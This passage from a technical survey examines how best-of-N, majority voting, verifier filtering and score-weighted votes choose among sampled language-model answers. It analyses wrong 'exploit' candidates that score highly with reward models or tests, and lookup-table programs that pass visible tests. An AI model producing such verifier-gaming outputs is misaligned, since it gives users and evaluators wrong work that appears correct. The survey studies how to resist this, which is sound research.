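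The choice of m limits exploits much as the choice of k does. A shared exploit that outranks everything wins every subset it appears in, so its share of the votes is 1 − (1 − e)^m. If five of 1,000 candidates share the exploit and m = 31 (about √N), the exploit gets 14% of the votes. It gets more than half once m reaches 139. As m approaches N, the method turns back into best-of-N, because at m = N the single highest scorer wins at least 63% of the subsets.

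Rakhsha and colleagues found that both m = √N and an automatic rule for choosing m performed nearly as well as the best possible setting. They tested the method with three generators, two reward models and five benchmarks, and it improved on best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations. On MATH-500 with 128 samples, the automatic rule beat best-of-N by 2.5 to 11.35 percentage points and a plain majority vote by about 2 to 5. Like other voting methods, it does badly when the most frequent winner of the subsets is wrong, because it then returns that answer almost every time, whereas best-of-N would sometimes be right by luck.

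### When filtering overturns a correct vote

Filtering harms the vote if it removes too many correct candidates while leaving a common wrong answer in place. Suppose that in a pool of 1,000 samples, 300 give the correct answer and 200 give the same wrong answer. The correct answer wins the plain vote by 300 to 200. If the verifier accepts 60% of the correct samples and all 200 samples with that wrong answer, the wrong answer wins the filtered vote by 200 to 180.

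This verifier could still look useful in a test. Suppose the other 500 candidates are scattered errors, and the verifier accepts 10% of them. It then accepts 60% of all correct candidates but only 36% of all wrong ones, and filtering raises the share of correct candidates from 30% to 42%. A developer who saw only these figures could conclude that the filter helps and miss that one wrong answer now has more votes than the correct one. The developer would have to count the votes for each answer on problems with known solutions to find this out.

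Li and Li prove that filtering with a verifier that never rejects a correct candidate cannot turn a correct plain vote into a wrong one. The correct answer keeps all its votes, and no other answer gains any. The result holds for any number of samples, even if they are not independent.

They tested such a filter on Word16, a task in which a model sorts 16 words. The filter checked that a response contained the right words the right number of times, but ignored their order. On 384 new problems, it raised the accuracy of the vote from 74.2% to 92.2%. It corrected 69 results and made no correct result wrong. It also removed 85% of the wrong votes. The wrong votes that remained agreed with one another more often than before, so a rise in the collision index after filtering does not mean that the filter did harm.

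Safe filters of this kind can still let exploits through. In the earlier counting problem, the answer must be at least 33, the number of multiples of 3, and at most 53, the total if no number were a multiple of both 3 and 5. A filter that enforces these limits never rejects the correct answer, 47, but it also accepts the exploit, 53. The guarantee does not extend to reward models, model judges or overly strict tests, which all sometimes reject correct work.

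### Evidence from learned and self-assigned scores

A model's confidence in its own text can also serve as the score. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured confidence from the probabilities that a model assigned to possible next tokens. They kept the most confident 10% or 90% of up to 512 responses and took a vote weighted by confidence. Weighting without a filter gave an average accuracy of 83.0% across 23 pairings of a model with a test, the same as a plain vote, so the differences below come mainly from the filter.

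| Model and mathematics contest | Plain vote | Top 90% | Top 50% | Top 25% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 73.4% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.4% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 79.5% | 79.4% | 77.9% |

Each figure is the best accuracy at any pool size up to 512. Stricter filtering helped DeepSeek-8B throughout, helped Qwen3-32B up to a point, and hurt Qwen3-8B. Across 20 combinations of model and contest, keeping the top 10% raised accuracy by up to 9.4 points in 12 and lowered it by up to 4.7 points in the other eight. Keeping the top 90% never changed accuracy by more than 0.73 points.

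A different confidence measure, averaged over the whole response, produced a larger loss. Keeping only the most confident 10% of GPT-OSS-120B's responses on HMMT 2025 reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 80.3%, a drop of about four of the contest's 30 problems. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to cases in which the model is confidently wrong. This is the harmful pattern from the invented example, in which the filter favours a wrong answer over the correct one.

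Asking the generator to grade its own responses creates a similar risk. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared a broad range of methods, including a vote among the top-scored half of the candidates. The model that wrote the responses also scored them from −100 to +100, which the team warned can introduce biases. Almost all the methods did worse than a plain majority vote for two models trained specifically for reasoning, though some of the more elaborate methods occasionally did better for general-purpose models. These results do not isolate the effect of the top-half filter, but they make the plain vote a necessary baseline for anyone who adds one.

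Labelled problems can help decide how many responses to keep. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) ranked responses by the probability the model assigned to its own text. It then used cross-validation to choose between keeping all of them, half, a quarter or only the top one, basing the choice for each problem on results from other problems. With 160 votes per problem, filtering raised average accuracy by 0.43 to 0.53 percentage points in three of the four pools of candidates. It gave no overall benefit in the pool with the most correlated errors, where it raised accuracy in six settings, lowered it in six and made no difference in four.

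## Deciding which answers count as the same

Before it counts votes, the software must decide which candidates give the same answer. This decision can change the winner even when the candidates and their scores stay the same. Suppose ten candidates pass the filter on a problem whose answer is three quarters. Four are correct and end in 3/4, 3/4, 6/8 and 0.75. The other six are exploits and end in 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.72.

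| Candidates count as the same if they have | Two largest groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 0.7 (three votes), 3/4 (two) | An exploit wins |
| Equal value | 0.75 (four), 0.7 (three) | The correct answer wins |
| Equal value after rounding to one decimal place | 0.7 (six), 0.8 (four) | An exploit wins |
| Equal value after rounding to a whole number | 1 (all ten) | Depends on which candidate represents the group |

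Comparing answers as text makes the groups too fine, so the correct vote splits three ways. The two rounding rules make the groups too coarse. Rounding to one decimal place merges the exploits with each other, so exploits that gave different answers now count as one shared answer. Rounding to a whole number merges them with the correct answers. If the software then returns the highest-scoring member of that group, an exploit with the top score wins, as it would under best-of-N.

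The larger the correct answer's lead, the more its votes can be split before it loses. In the running example, 1,000 samples give the correct answer 270 votes and the most common ordinary error 10, so the correct answer could be split into 26 equal groups and still win. A numerical answer can rarely be written in that many ways, but a program can, because two programs for the same task almost never have identical text.

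### Mathematical answers

Normalisation removes differences in notation. The software deletes spaces and formatting commands, reduces fractions to lowest terms and converts decimals to fractions. It then groups candidates whose answers have the same standard form. Normalisation rules can also introduce errors. Deleting percent signs turns 75% into 75, which no longer matches 0.75. Deleting commas turns "1,234" into a single number, even if the intended answer is the pair 1 and 234.

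Formulas also need a test of symbolic equality. To compare (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1, a computer algebra system subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. No procedure can decide this for every formula built from standard functions, so a failure to reach zero does not prove that two answers differ. The software can instead evaluate both formulas at random values of x, but this may count different formulas as the same. For example, √(x²) and x differ only when x is negative, so a test that samples only positive values would treat them as equal.

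Matching answers within a tolerance causes a problem for voting that it does not cause for grading, because a vote compares candidates with each other rather than with one known correct answer. With a tolerance of 0.01, 0.70 matches 0.71 and 0.71 matches 0.72, but 0.70 does not match 0.72, so the groups depend on the order in which the software processes the answers. Comparing standard forms avoids this because the forms must match exactly.

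### Running programs on fresh inputs

Software can group programs by what they do. Suppose the task is to decide whether a whole number is prime, and the visible tests cover the numbers from 2 to 8. Two kinds of wrong program pass every test. One labels 2 and all odd numbers prime. The other stores the seven expected results in a table and returns "not prime" for any other number.

| Program | Visible tests (2 to 8) | Output for 9 | Output for 11 |
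|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passes all | Not prime | Prime |
| Odd rule | Passes all | Prime | Prime |
| Lookup table | Passes all | Not prime | Not prime |

The filter has already selected programs that agree on 2 to 8, so voting on those inputs cannot distinguish them. It has not selected for agreement on 9 and 11, where the three kinds of program behave differently. If four survivors are correct, three use the odd rule, and three use a lookup table, the correct group wins by four votes to three and three.

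AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, ran up to a million sampled programs per problem on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded the roughly 99% that failed. A separate model wrote new inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on these inputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to ten. With 100,000 samples per problem, grouping raised the share of test problems solved from 27.7% to 29.6%. A large group of exploits could win a vote, but here it would use up only one of the ten submissions.

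Fresh inputs separate two programs only if the programs' outputs differ on at least one of them. If a wrong program's output differs from the correct one's on a share d of the inputs, the two programs will match on all of R independent inputs with probability (1 − d)^R. For d = 1%, that probability is 61% with 50 inputs and 5% with 300. In the password task described earlier, if every new password was already text, the 25 faulty patches would stay grouped with the correct ones no matter how many passwords were tried.

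Correct programs can also give different outputs on fresh inputs. Given a negative number, one correct prime checker might answer "not prime" while another stops with an error, because the task didn't specify how to handle negative numbers. Some tasks, such as finding a shortest route through a maze, can have several valid answers. Outputs also don't show everything that matters, such as whether a program is too slow or insecure.

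### Exact matches and partial agreement

The three methods below differ in how closely two programs must agree to support each other. All three use the vote alone, without first filtering by a verifier's score.

*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) counts programs as the same only if their results match exactly on every test input. A language model describes ten kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and writes five examples of each. The software runs 50 candidate programs on these inputs, records every output or type of error, and groups programs with identical records. The method returns the shortest program from the largest group that ran without errors, or from the largest group overall if every group had errors.

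The team tested three Gemini models, each at three levels of thinking, on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python exercises with extended tests. In all 18 combinations, the best vote that kept errors in the record beat a stricter vote by 19 to 52 percentage points. The stricter vote discards a program after a single error, even if the input was invalid. It is a weak baseline, because it did worse than taking the first candidate with valid syntax. Semantic voting did better than that first candidate in seven combinations, the same in four and worse in seven, with differences between −1.9 and +1.8 points. The exercises left little room for improvement, since the largest group typically held 38 to 48 of the 50 programs.

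The choice of inputs mattered more than the voting rule. For Gemini 3 Flash at medium thinking, accuracy on HumanEval+ was about 86% with only the examples in the problem statement as inputs, 89% with random inputs and 97% with inputs from the described categories. For any given set of inputs, the accuracies of three voting rules were within 1.4 points of each other.

Under exact matching, a single input on which correct programs disagree can split them into separate groups, so *Majority Voting for Code Generation* gives partial credit. It discards any program that fails on even one input, then gives each remaining program a point for every output it shares with another. The program with the most points wins. With 64 samples from a small Qwen3 model, this vote solved 41.2% of the competition problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 30.8% for an average single sample. At least one sample was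 correct on 48.9% of the problems, so the vote captured more than half of the possible gain. Voting by the similarity of the programs' text brought only marginal gains. The experiment used the benchmark's own test inputs, so a system that has to generate its inputs may gain less.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, present a third method, DiffCodeGen, which gets its inputs by fuzzing. Fuzzing repeatedly alters inputs and keeps those that make a program run new parts of its code. DiffCodeGen fuzzes one candidate for a minute, then runs all the candidates on the resulting inputs. It measures the distance between two programs as the share of inputs on which their results differ. It then merges the closest groups of programs until two groups remain, and returns the most central program in the larger one.

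With 18 samples, DiffCodeGen beat a single response on LiveCodeBench by 0.5 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and the sampling method. Most of the gain seems to come from comparing the candidates' behaviour, and little from grouping them. For GPT-4.1-nano, a single response solved 47.4% of the 511 problems. Returning the most central candidate without grouping solved 53.4%, and using two groups solved 54.4%, or five more problems.

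The three rules can choose different programs from the same pool. The first pool below has two correct prime checkers, four programs that treat odd numbers as prime, and four lookup tables. The second has four correct checkers, three programs that look only for the factors 2 and 5, and three that look only for 2 and 7. All the programs pass the visible tests from 2 to 8.

| Pool | Fresh inputs | Exact groups | Partial credit | Two clusters |
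|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9, 11 | Wrong (two groups of four beat two) | Correct (10 points to 8 and 8) | Wrong |
| Second | 9, 25, 27, 49, 81 | Correct (4 votes to 3 and 3) | Wrong (23 points each to 21) | Wrong (6 votes to 4) |

In the first pool, the wrong programs fail on different inputs. The lookup tables agree with the correct programs on 9, and the odd rules agree with them on 11, which gives the correct minority enough partial credit to win. In the second pool, both kinds of wrong program classify 9, 27 and 81 as prime, and partial credit for this agreement changes a correct result to a wrong one. The clustering rule fails on the second pool for the same reason. On the first, it groups the two correct programs with four wrong ones, and the most central program in that group is wrong. Partial credit therefore works well when wrong programs fail on different inputs, while exact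 groups are safer when different exploits share some wrong outputs.

### What the proof in CoSPlay covers

*CoSPlay* applies a vote after a filter, and the model writes both the programs and the tests. It treats an error as missing evidence, so two programs conflict only if both produce an output for the same input and the outputs differ. A program that crashes on almost every input could then fit into nearly any group. To limit this, the method ranks groups by how many valid outputs their members share, which is the same as ranking by size when no program crashes. In the full system, adding the vote to the filter raised average accuracy from 32.6% to 33.2% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 41.2% to 42.0% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

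The paper also proves that, with enough inputs and candidates, the largest group is the correct one. Let α be the chance that a program that survives the filter is correct, and let R be the number of random valid inputs. A program's signature is the list of its R outputs. The proof assumes that there is a number β below 1 that limits how predictable wrong programs are: on a random input, no wrong program gives any particular output with probability above β. The argument then has four steps:

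1. Every correct program has the correct signature, so a random survivor has it with probability at least α.
2. A wrong program matches each entry of a given wrong signature with probability at most β. The inputs are independent, so it matches all R entries with probability at most β^R.
3. The correct signature is therefore more likely than any given wrong one by at least α − (1 − α)β^R. This approaches α as R grows, so it is positive once R is large enough.
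4. As the number of candidates grows, the share of candidates with each signature approaches its probability, and the correct group becomes the largest.

This argument fails when the wrong programs share an exploit. Suppose that 40% of the surviving prime checkers are correct and 60% use the odd rule. The odd rule answers "prime" for about half of random whole numbers, so β is about 0.5 and the assumption holds. By step 3, with ten inputs, the correct signature should lead by at least 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5^10, or almost 40 percentage points. But all the odd-rule programs give the same outputs on the same ten numbers, so in a pool of ten they win by six votes to four. Adding inputs doesn't make their outputs differ, and adding candidates makes them more likely to win.

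The proof has a gap because it defines the correct signature as whatever a correct program outputs on the inputs drawn, but treats a wrong signature as a list fixed in advance, which a wrong program is unlikely to match by chance. In a real vote, the wrong group's signature is also whatever its programs output on the inputs drawn, and those programs match each other automatically. Step 4 needs the share of each signature given those common inputs, while steps 2 and 3 average over all the inputs that could have been drawn.

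The proposition therefore does not cover the case where many candidates share the same wrong behaviour. Fresh inputs can separate candidates that behave differently, but the number of candidates with each behaviour stays the same. The threshold condition from the previous section therefore still applies after the behaviours have been separated, and correct programs must outnumber the programs with any one wrong behaviour among the survivors.

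Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) state a similar theorem in *UCoder* with a more transparent assumption. They assume that any two wrong programs give the same output on a test with probability at most p, where p is below 1. With n candidates and T tests, the chance that some pair of wrong programs agrees on every test is at most n²p^T. For 100 candidates and p = 0.5, 20 tests bring this below 1%. When no such pair exists, each wrong program is alone in its group, and two correct programs are enough to win. The assumption excludes shared exploits, since two programs with the same behaviour agree with probability 1.

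Whether real wrong programs are scattered enough depends on the problem. In the *CoSPlay* experiments, wrong programs mostly formed groups of one or two, while correct ones were concentrated in large groups. But Jiang and colleagues found that their vote missed an available correct program in 119 cases, which came from only 52 problems. The vote failed on 34 of those problems under more than one combination of model and thinking level, which suggests that some problems reliably lead to the same mistake.

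### Free text and graded votes

Essays and open-ended replies seldom match exactly, so a vote needs a measure of how similar they are. Minimum Bayes risk selection, a method from decision theory, returns the response with the highest average similarity to all the samples. If U(y, y′) is the similarity of two responses, the method chooses the response y that maximises

(1/N) × Σ U(y, y′),

where the sum runs over the N samples y′. If U is 1 for the same answer and 0 otherwise, this is a majority vote. If U counts matching outputs, it is the partial-credit vote for programs.

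*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) uses this average to restrain best-of-N. It measures similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The method multiplies each response's average similarity by a weight, adds the response's verifier score, and returns the response with the highest total. A weight of zero gives best-of-N, and a very large weight gives pure minimum Bayes risk selection.

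The team drew up to 128 responses per prompt and tried three reward models as the verifier, with a more accurate reward model standing in for true quality. The combined method beat both best-of-N and pure minimum Bayes risk selection in most settings. The best weight ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the reward model and the data, so it needs tuning, although about ten example prompts were enough. The method compares responses in pairs, so the computation grows with the square of the pool size, and 128 responses form 8,128 pairs.

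The similarity term penalises an exploit that reads unlike the other responses. It offers little protection against a false claim in otherwise ordinary text, because a sentence and its negation can have similar embeddings.

Averaging can also favour a response that belongs to no group. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give the example of a support agent who must send a customer either repair steps or a draft email requesting a replacement, but not both. The standard method chose a reply that mixed the two, since it was fairly similar to everything. The team then built 3,000 sets of responses that differed in type, such as questions and offers or lists and paragraphs, and checked whether the method would still pick the same response if it saw only responses of that type. It did in only 36% of cases with one common similarity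 measure and 48% with another. Clustering the responses first, or ignoring similarities below a cutoff, made the choice more consistent. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests, such changes raised the win rate against GPT-4o by up to 13.7 percentage points.

*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) converts each response into a form that suits the task and then computes the best answer in that form, which may not match any of the samples. For example, if the task is to estimate a number and the loss is the squared error, the best answer is the average of the estimates. If a verifier filters the samples, it would not have scored a new answer produced this way, so that answer would need a separate check.

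## Weighting votes by the verifier's score

A cutoff ignores much of the information in the scores. A candidate that barely passes gets the same vote as one with a perfect score, and one just below the cutoff gets no vote at all. Other rules use the scores themselves and often raise average accuracy, but several of them also restore some of the advantage that exploits get from high scores under best-of-N.

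The rules below all run on the same invented pool of ten candidates for the earlier counting problem.

| Answer | Verifier scores |
|---|---|
| 53 (exploit) | 0.98 |
| 47 (correct) | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 |
| 46 (ordinary error) | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 |

Best-of-N returns 53 and a plain vote returns 46. A vote among candidates that score at least 0.7 returns 47, by three votes to one.

### Summed scores

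The simplest weighted vote adds up the scores in each answer group and returns the answer with the largest total. In the pool, 46 has a total of 2.85, 47 has 2.55 and 53 has 0.98. The vote returns 46, the ordinary error, because its six mediocre scores add up to more than the three good scores for 47.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, worked out what happens to such votes as the number of samples grows. The accuracy of a plain vote approaches the share of problems on which the correct answer is the generator's most probable one. With summed scores, what counts is each answer's probability multiplied by its average score. If s is the average score of correct candidates and s_w that of candidates with wrong answer w, the correct answer wins a large vote when

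p × s > p_w × s_w for every wrong answer w.

This is the earlier threshold condition with average scores instead of acceptance rates. A filter is the special case where every score is 0 or 1. Expected accuracy approaches its limit exponentially fast, so extra samples soon stop helping.

The condition shows why summing does little when scores are close together. If all of a judge's scores lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the ratio of two average scores is at most 1.22. Summing can then make the correct answer win only if the leading wrong answer has less than 1.22 times as many votes as the correct one.

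Weighting is sure to raise the limit only if the reward model scores correct solutions higher, on average, than each common wrong answer. Wu and colleagues informally give a weaker condition, that correct solutions score higher on average than wrong ones overall. This is not enough, because an average over all wrong answers can hide a common one that scores higher. The harmful filter described earlier also favoured correct candidates on average, yet it overturned a correct vote. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, weighted voting consistently beat plain voting.

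Sums also depend on where the scale has its zero, because an extra vote with a negative score lowers an answer's total. This may explain a result Rakhsha and colleagues report for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator and the GRM reward model, summing raw scores gave the right answer on 36% of questions, compared with 76% for a plain vote and 78% for best-of-N. With a newer Skywork reward model, summing reached 76% on the same test.

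In very small pools, scores help mainly by breaking ties. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) tested a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500. With two responses per problem, a plain vote was right on 70.0% of problems, slightly below the 71.0% of greedy decoding, because two different answers always tie. Weighting the votes by score raised accuracy to 72.7%.

Dividing each answer's total by the sum of all the totals gives shares that look like probabilities. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses this as a baseline but points out that when answers arrive one at a time, the first always gets a share of 100% because it has no competitors yet. The baseline therefore waits for a minimum number of candidates.

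### Weights from the probability of being correct

Probability theory gives a more principled way to weight votes. In *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the answer most likely to be correct given all the candidates and their scores.

Suppose a problem has M possible answers, all equally likely before anyone sees the candidates. The generator gives the correct answer with probability q and each wrong answer with probability (1 − q)/(M − 1). Let f₁(r) be the probability of score r for a correct candidate and f₀(r) the probability of that score for a wrong one. If answer A is correct, each candidate that gave A has likelihood q × f₁(r), and every other candidate has likelihood f₀(r) × (1 − q)/(M − 1). Assuming that the candidates are independent, the likelihoods multiply. Taking logarithms and removing the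 terms that are the same for every answer leaves a weighted vote, in which a candidate with score r has weight

w(r) = ln( f₁(r) / f₀(r) ) + ln( q(M − 1) / (1 − q) ).

The first term measures how strongly the score indicates that a candidate is correct, and the second measures how much more often the generator gives the correct answer than any particular wrong one.

In a simple example, a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, and the generator is right 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over seven wrong answers. An accepted candidate then has weight ln 9 + ln 3 = 3 ln 3, and a rejected one has weight −ln 9 + ln 3 = −ln 3. In units of ln 3, each accepted candidate adds three to its answer's total and each rejected candidate subtracts one. Rejected candidates therefore count as evidence against their answers, whereas a filter would ignore them.

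The idea is older than language models. *Group Decisions based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* (2020) credits work from 1982 and 1983 with the optimal weights for yes-or-no questions, which are the logarithms of each voter's odds of being right. A voter who is right 90% of the time has weight ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 and one who is right 51% of the time has weight 0.04, so one voter of the first kind outweighs 54 of the second.

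Nobody knows f₁, f₀ and q exactly for a new problem, so Kuang and colleagues also tried two simpler weights:

- log-odds: w(r) = ln( r/(1 − r) ) − ln( b₀/(1 − b₀) )
- linear: w(r) = r − b₀

Both weights are negative for scores below b₀, which the developer chooses using problems with known answers. With b₀ = 0.5, the log-odds totals in the pool are 5.3 for the correct answer, 3.9 for the exploit and −0.6 for the ordinary error. The linear totals are 1.05, 0.48 and −0.15. Both rules return the correct answer, 47, and avoid the mistake that came from summing scores, because repeating a low-scoring answer no longer raises its total.

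The experiments paired five generators with seven process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The results below are averages over the five generators, with 32 samples per MATH problem.

| Verifier | Plain vote | Best-of-N | Summed scores | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
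| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2% | 65.3% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

Log-odds weights improve on summed scores by anywhere from almost nothing to more than three points. On average over all 35 pairs, they overtook summed scores using about 37% of the samples on MATH and 21% on MATH-500. Best-of-N still scored higher with some pairs. With the Skywork verifier and solutions from DeepSeek-7B, for example, it scored 66.1%, against 65.5% for log-odds weights.

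Estimating the full formula from data worked less well than using the simple rules. The best weights varied greatly from problem to problem, and for most verifiers the estimate of q was off by more than 0.2 on average.

Shared exploits break the formula's assumptions. The formula counts ten candidates with the same mistake as ten independent pieces of evidence, and it assumes wrong answers are spread evenly when one of them may dominate. Log-odds weights also grow without limit as scores approach 1. If the lone exploit in the pool scored 0.996 instead of 0.98, its weight would be 5.5 and it would beat all three correct candidates together. Capping the weights prevents this. The linear rule already limits each vote to 1 − b₀.

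### Discounting answers with little support

Another approach takes the average score of each answer group and subtracts a penalty that is larger for smaller groups. Shi and Jin (2025) introduced it in *Heimdall* for a verifier that writes out its reasoning before accepting or rejecting a solution. Such a verifier can reach different verdicts on the same solution, so they ran it several times on each one.

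They treated the choice as a bandit problem, a standard model of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each answer is a machine and each verdict is one play. An average over few plays is unreliable, so a cautious player subtracts an allowance for uncertainty. With N solutions, V verdicts on each and n solutions in an answer group, the group's value is

average verdict − α × ln(NV) / (nV + 1).

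The developer sets α. At α = 0, the answer with the highest average verifier score wins, and at very large α, the most common answer wins. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, the method raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 54.2% to 70.0% with 16 times the computation, and to 83.3% with more.

Running the verifier many times is expensive. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, in *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling*, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model that scores each solution once, together with a different penalty:

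average score − α × √( ln N / (n + 1) ), with α = 1.

One example is an AIME 2024 geometry problem whose answer is 113. The most common answer among the candidates was 115, so a plain vote failed. A solution ending in 250 had the highest score, so best-of-N also failed. The discounted rule returned 113, which had better scores than 115 and more support than 250.

With 32 candidates per problem, the rule was right on 86.5% of AIME 2024 problems, against 83.4% for a plain vote and 79.3% for the verifier alone. On AIME 2025 the figures were 70.2%, 66.6% and 62.7%.

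The exact formula may matter less than using both votes and verifier scores. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), by the same team, compared summed scores with the first type of penalty, using a smaller verifier. Summed scores reached 85.6% on AIME 2024 and 68.8% on AIME 2025, while the penalty rule reached 85.5% and 69.1%. Both rules beat a plain vote and best-of-N on both contests, and scoring the candidates took 2% as much computation as generating them.

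In the ten-candidate pool, the first penalty with α = 0.5 and one verdict per candidate gives scores of 0.56 for the answer 47, 0.40 for 53 and 0.31 for 46, so it picks 47. The square-root version also picks 47.

The penalty protects against exploits only while the number of candidates in their group is small, whatever their share of the pool. In the running example, 10,000 samples contain about 50 exploits. If they all give the same answer, the first penalty lowers their average by only 0.09. If they also have perfect scores, their answer wins unless the correct candidates, which outnumber them 60 to one, average more than 0.91. The square-root penalty shrinks more slowly but also approaches zero. In a large enough pool, both rules return the answer with the best average score, however rare it is.

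Repeated verdicts weaken the protection in the same way. In a pool of 32, increasing the number of verdicts per solution from one to 16 cuts the penalty on a lone candidate by almost four fifths. The smaller penalty makes sense if the verifier's mistakes are random, but a verifier with a systematic bias makes the same mistake each time. Shi and Jin found that their verifier's accuracy levelled off at 97.5% on AIME 2024 solutions and 96.0% on AIME 2025 solutions, and they attributed the remaining errors to biases that more computation could not remove.

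### Majority-of-the-Bests

The Majority-of-the-Bests method of Rakhsha and colleagues repeatedly runs best-of-m on random resamples of the pool and returns the most frequent winner. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so a single extreme score has limited influence.

The motivation is that best-of-N often favours the correct answer without choosing it reliably. For one generator and reward model, best-of-64 succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time on about 175 of 500 mathematics questions. More samples may not make it reliable. Suppose a correct candidate is c times as likely as a wrong one to get an extremely high score. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, if neither kind has a higher maximum score, the success rate of best-of-N approaches

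cp / (1 + (c − 1)p).

With p = 0.3 and c = 3, that is 56%, regardless of how many samples the system draws. A method that could identify the most likely output of best-of-N would always be right on such a problem.

Running best-of-m on groups resampled with replacement from the pool gives a more accurate estimate of that output than splitting the pool into separate groups. Resampling reuses each candidate in many groups, while splitting 128 candidates makes only 16 groups of eight.

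The software doesn't need to draw the resamples at all. Rank the candidates from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest). The candidate at rank j wins if all m draws come from the lowest j ranks and at least one of them is rank j itself. Without tied scores, the probability of this is

(j/N)^m − ((j − 1)/N)^m.

Adding these probabilities within each answer group gives the exact result. In the pool of ten with m = 3, the exploit wins 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the resamples. The three correct candidates win 0.9³ − 0.6³ = 51.3%, and the ordinary errors win the remaining 21.6%, so the method returns 47.

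The result depends on the resample size, m. At m = 1 the method is a plain vote and returns 46. Any m from 2 to 6 gives 47, and from m = 7 upwards the exploit wins. At m = N the method makes the same choice as best-of-N, because a resample misses the top-ranked candidate with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at most 36.8%. This is why the proof that resampling gives an accurate estimate requires m to grow with the pool while m/N shrinks towards zero.

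The automatic rule for setting m tries N, then 75% of N, then 75% of that, and so on. It picks a size at which the distribution of winning answers changes least from one step to the next.

The paper reports that the method improved on best-of-N in 25 of 30 set-ups, but its detailed results for the automatic rule show higher accuracy in 23, equal accuracy in two and lower accuracy in five. The losses were all on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, and none exceeded 0.9 points. The automatic rule beat a plain vote in all 30 set-ups. Summed scores remain competitive when the verifier is good. With the newer Skywork model, they beat the automatic rule in five of 15 further set-ups.

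As shown earlier, a shared exploit that always has the top scores wins a fraction 1 − (1 − e)^m of the resamples. For a pool of 1,024, the square-root rule sets m = 32, so an exploit with e = 0.5% wins 14.8% of the resamples. It loses the final vote if the correct answer wins most of the other 85.2%. If those are split among many answers, the exploit can win the vote with far less than half of the resamples.

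Even when the correct answer wins all the other resamples, m must stay below about 0.69/e. The square-root rule eventually breaks this limit.

| Exploit share of the pool | Largest m at which the exploit can lose | Pool size at which m = √N is too large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 138 | 19,321 |
| 1% | 68 | 4,761 |
| 5% | 13 | 196 |

The accuracy proof is consistent with this. It shows that resampling correctly estimates what best-of-m would return, and for large m, best-of-m returns the exploit. Someone who suspects exploits should therefore cap m instead of letting it grow with the pool.

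### Best-of-Majority

Best-of-Majority reverses the order of filter-then-vote. It removes rare answers first and then chooses by score. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, designed it for tasks that allow up to k submitted answers and count as solved if any of them is correct. The method has four steps:

1. Sample N candidates and group them by answer.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the pool is below a threshold t.
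3. Score the remaining answers. In the experiments, an answer's score was the average over its candidates.
4. Return the k answers with the highest scores, or all of them if no more than k remain.

In the pool of ten, a threshold of 20% removes the exploit. The correct answer then wins with an average of 0.85, against 0.475 for the ordinary error.

The guarantee assumes a single correct answer, which the generator gives with probability p. Let ε² be the verifier's average squared error over the generator's samples, and let ε_c be its error on the correct answer. With t = 3p/4, the argument runs as follows:

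1. In a large enough pool, the correct answer appears more often than the threshold and survives. Any other survivor very probably has a true share of at least p/4.
2. A verifier with average squared error ε² cannot be badly wrong about a common answer. On an answer with a share of at least p/4, its error is at most 2ε/√p. Among k such answers, the smallest error is at most 2ε/√(pk).
3. If the correct answer is not among the k returned, all of them scored at least as high as it did. The true quality of the best one therefore falls short by at most ε_c + 2ε/√(pk).

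The chance that step 1 fails is at most (5/p) × e^(−pN/32). For p = 0.3 and N = 1,000 samples, this bound is about 0.1%. For p = 0.01, it takes about 35,000 samples to bring the bound down to 1%.

This bound shrinks as the number of submissions rises and, unlike the worst-case loss of best-of-N, doesn't grow with the pool. Di and colleagues also prove that no method using the same information can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

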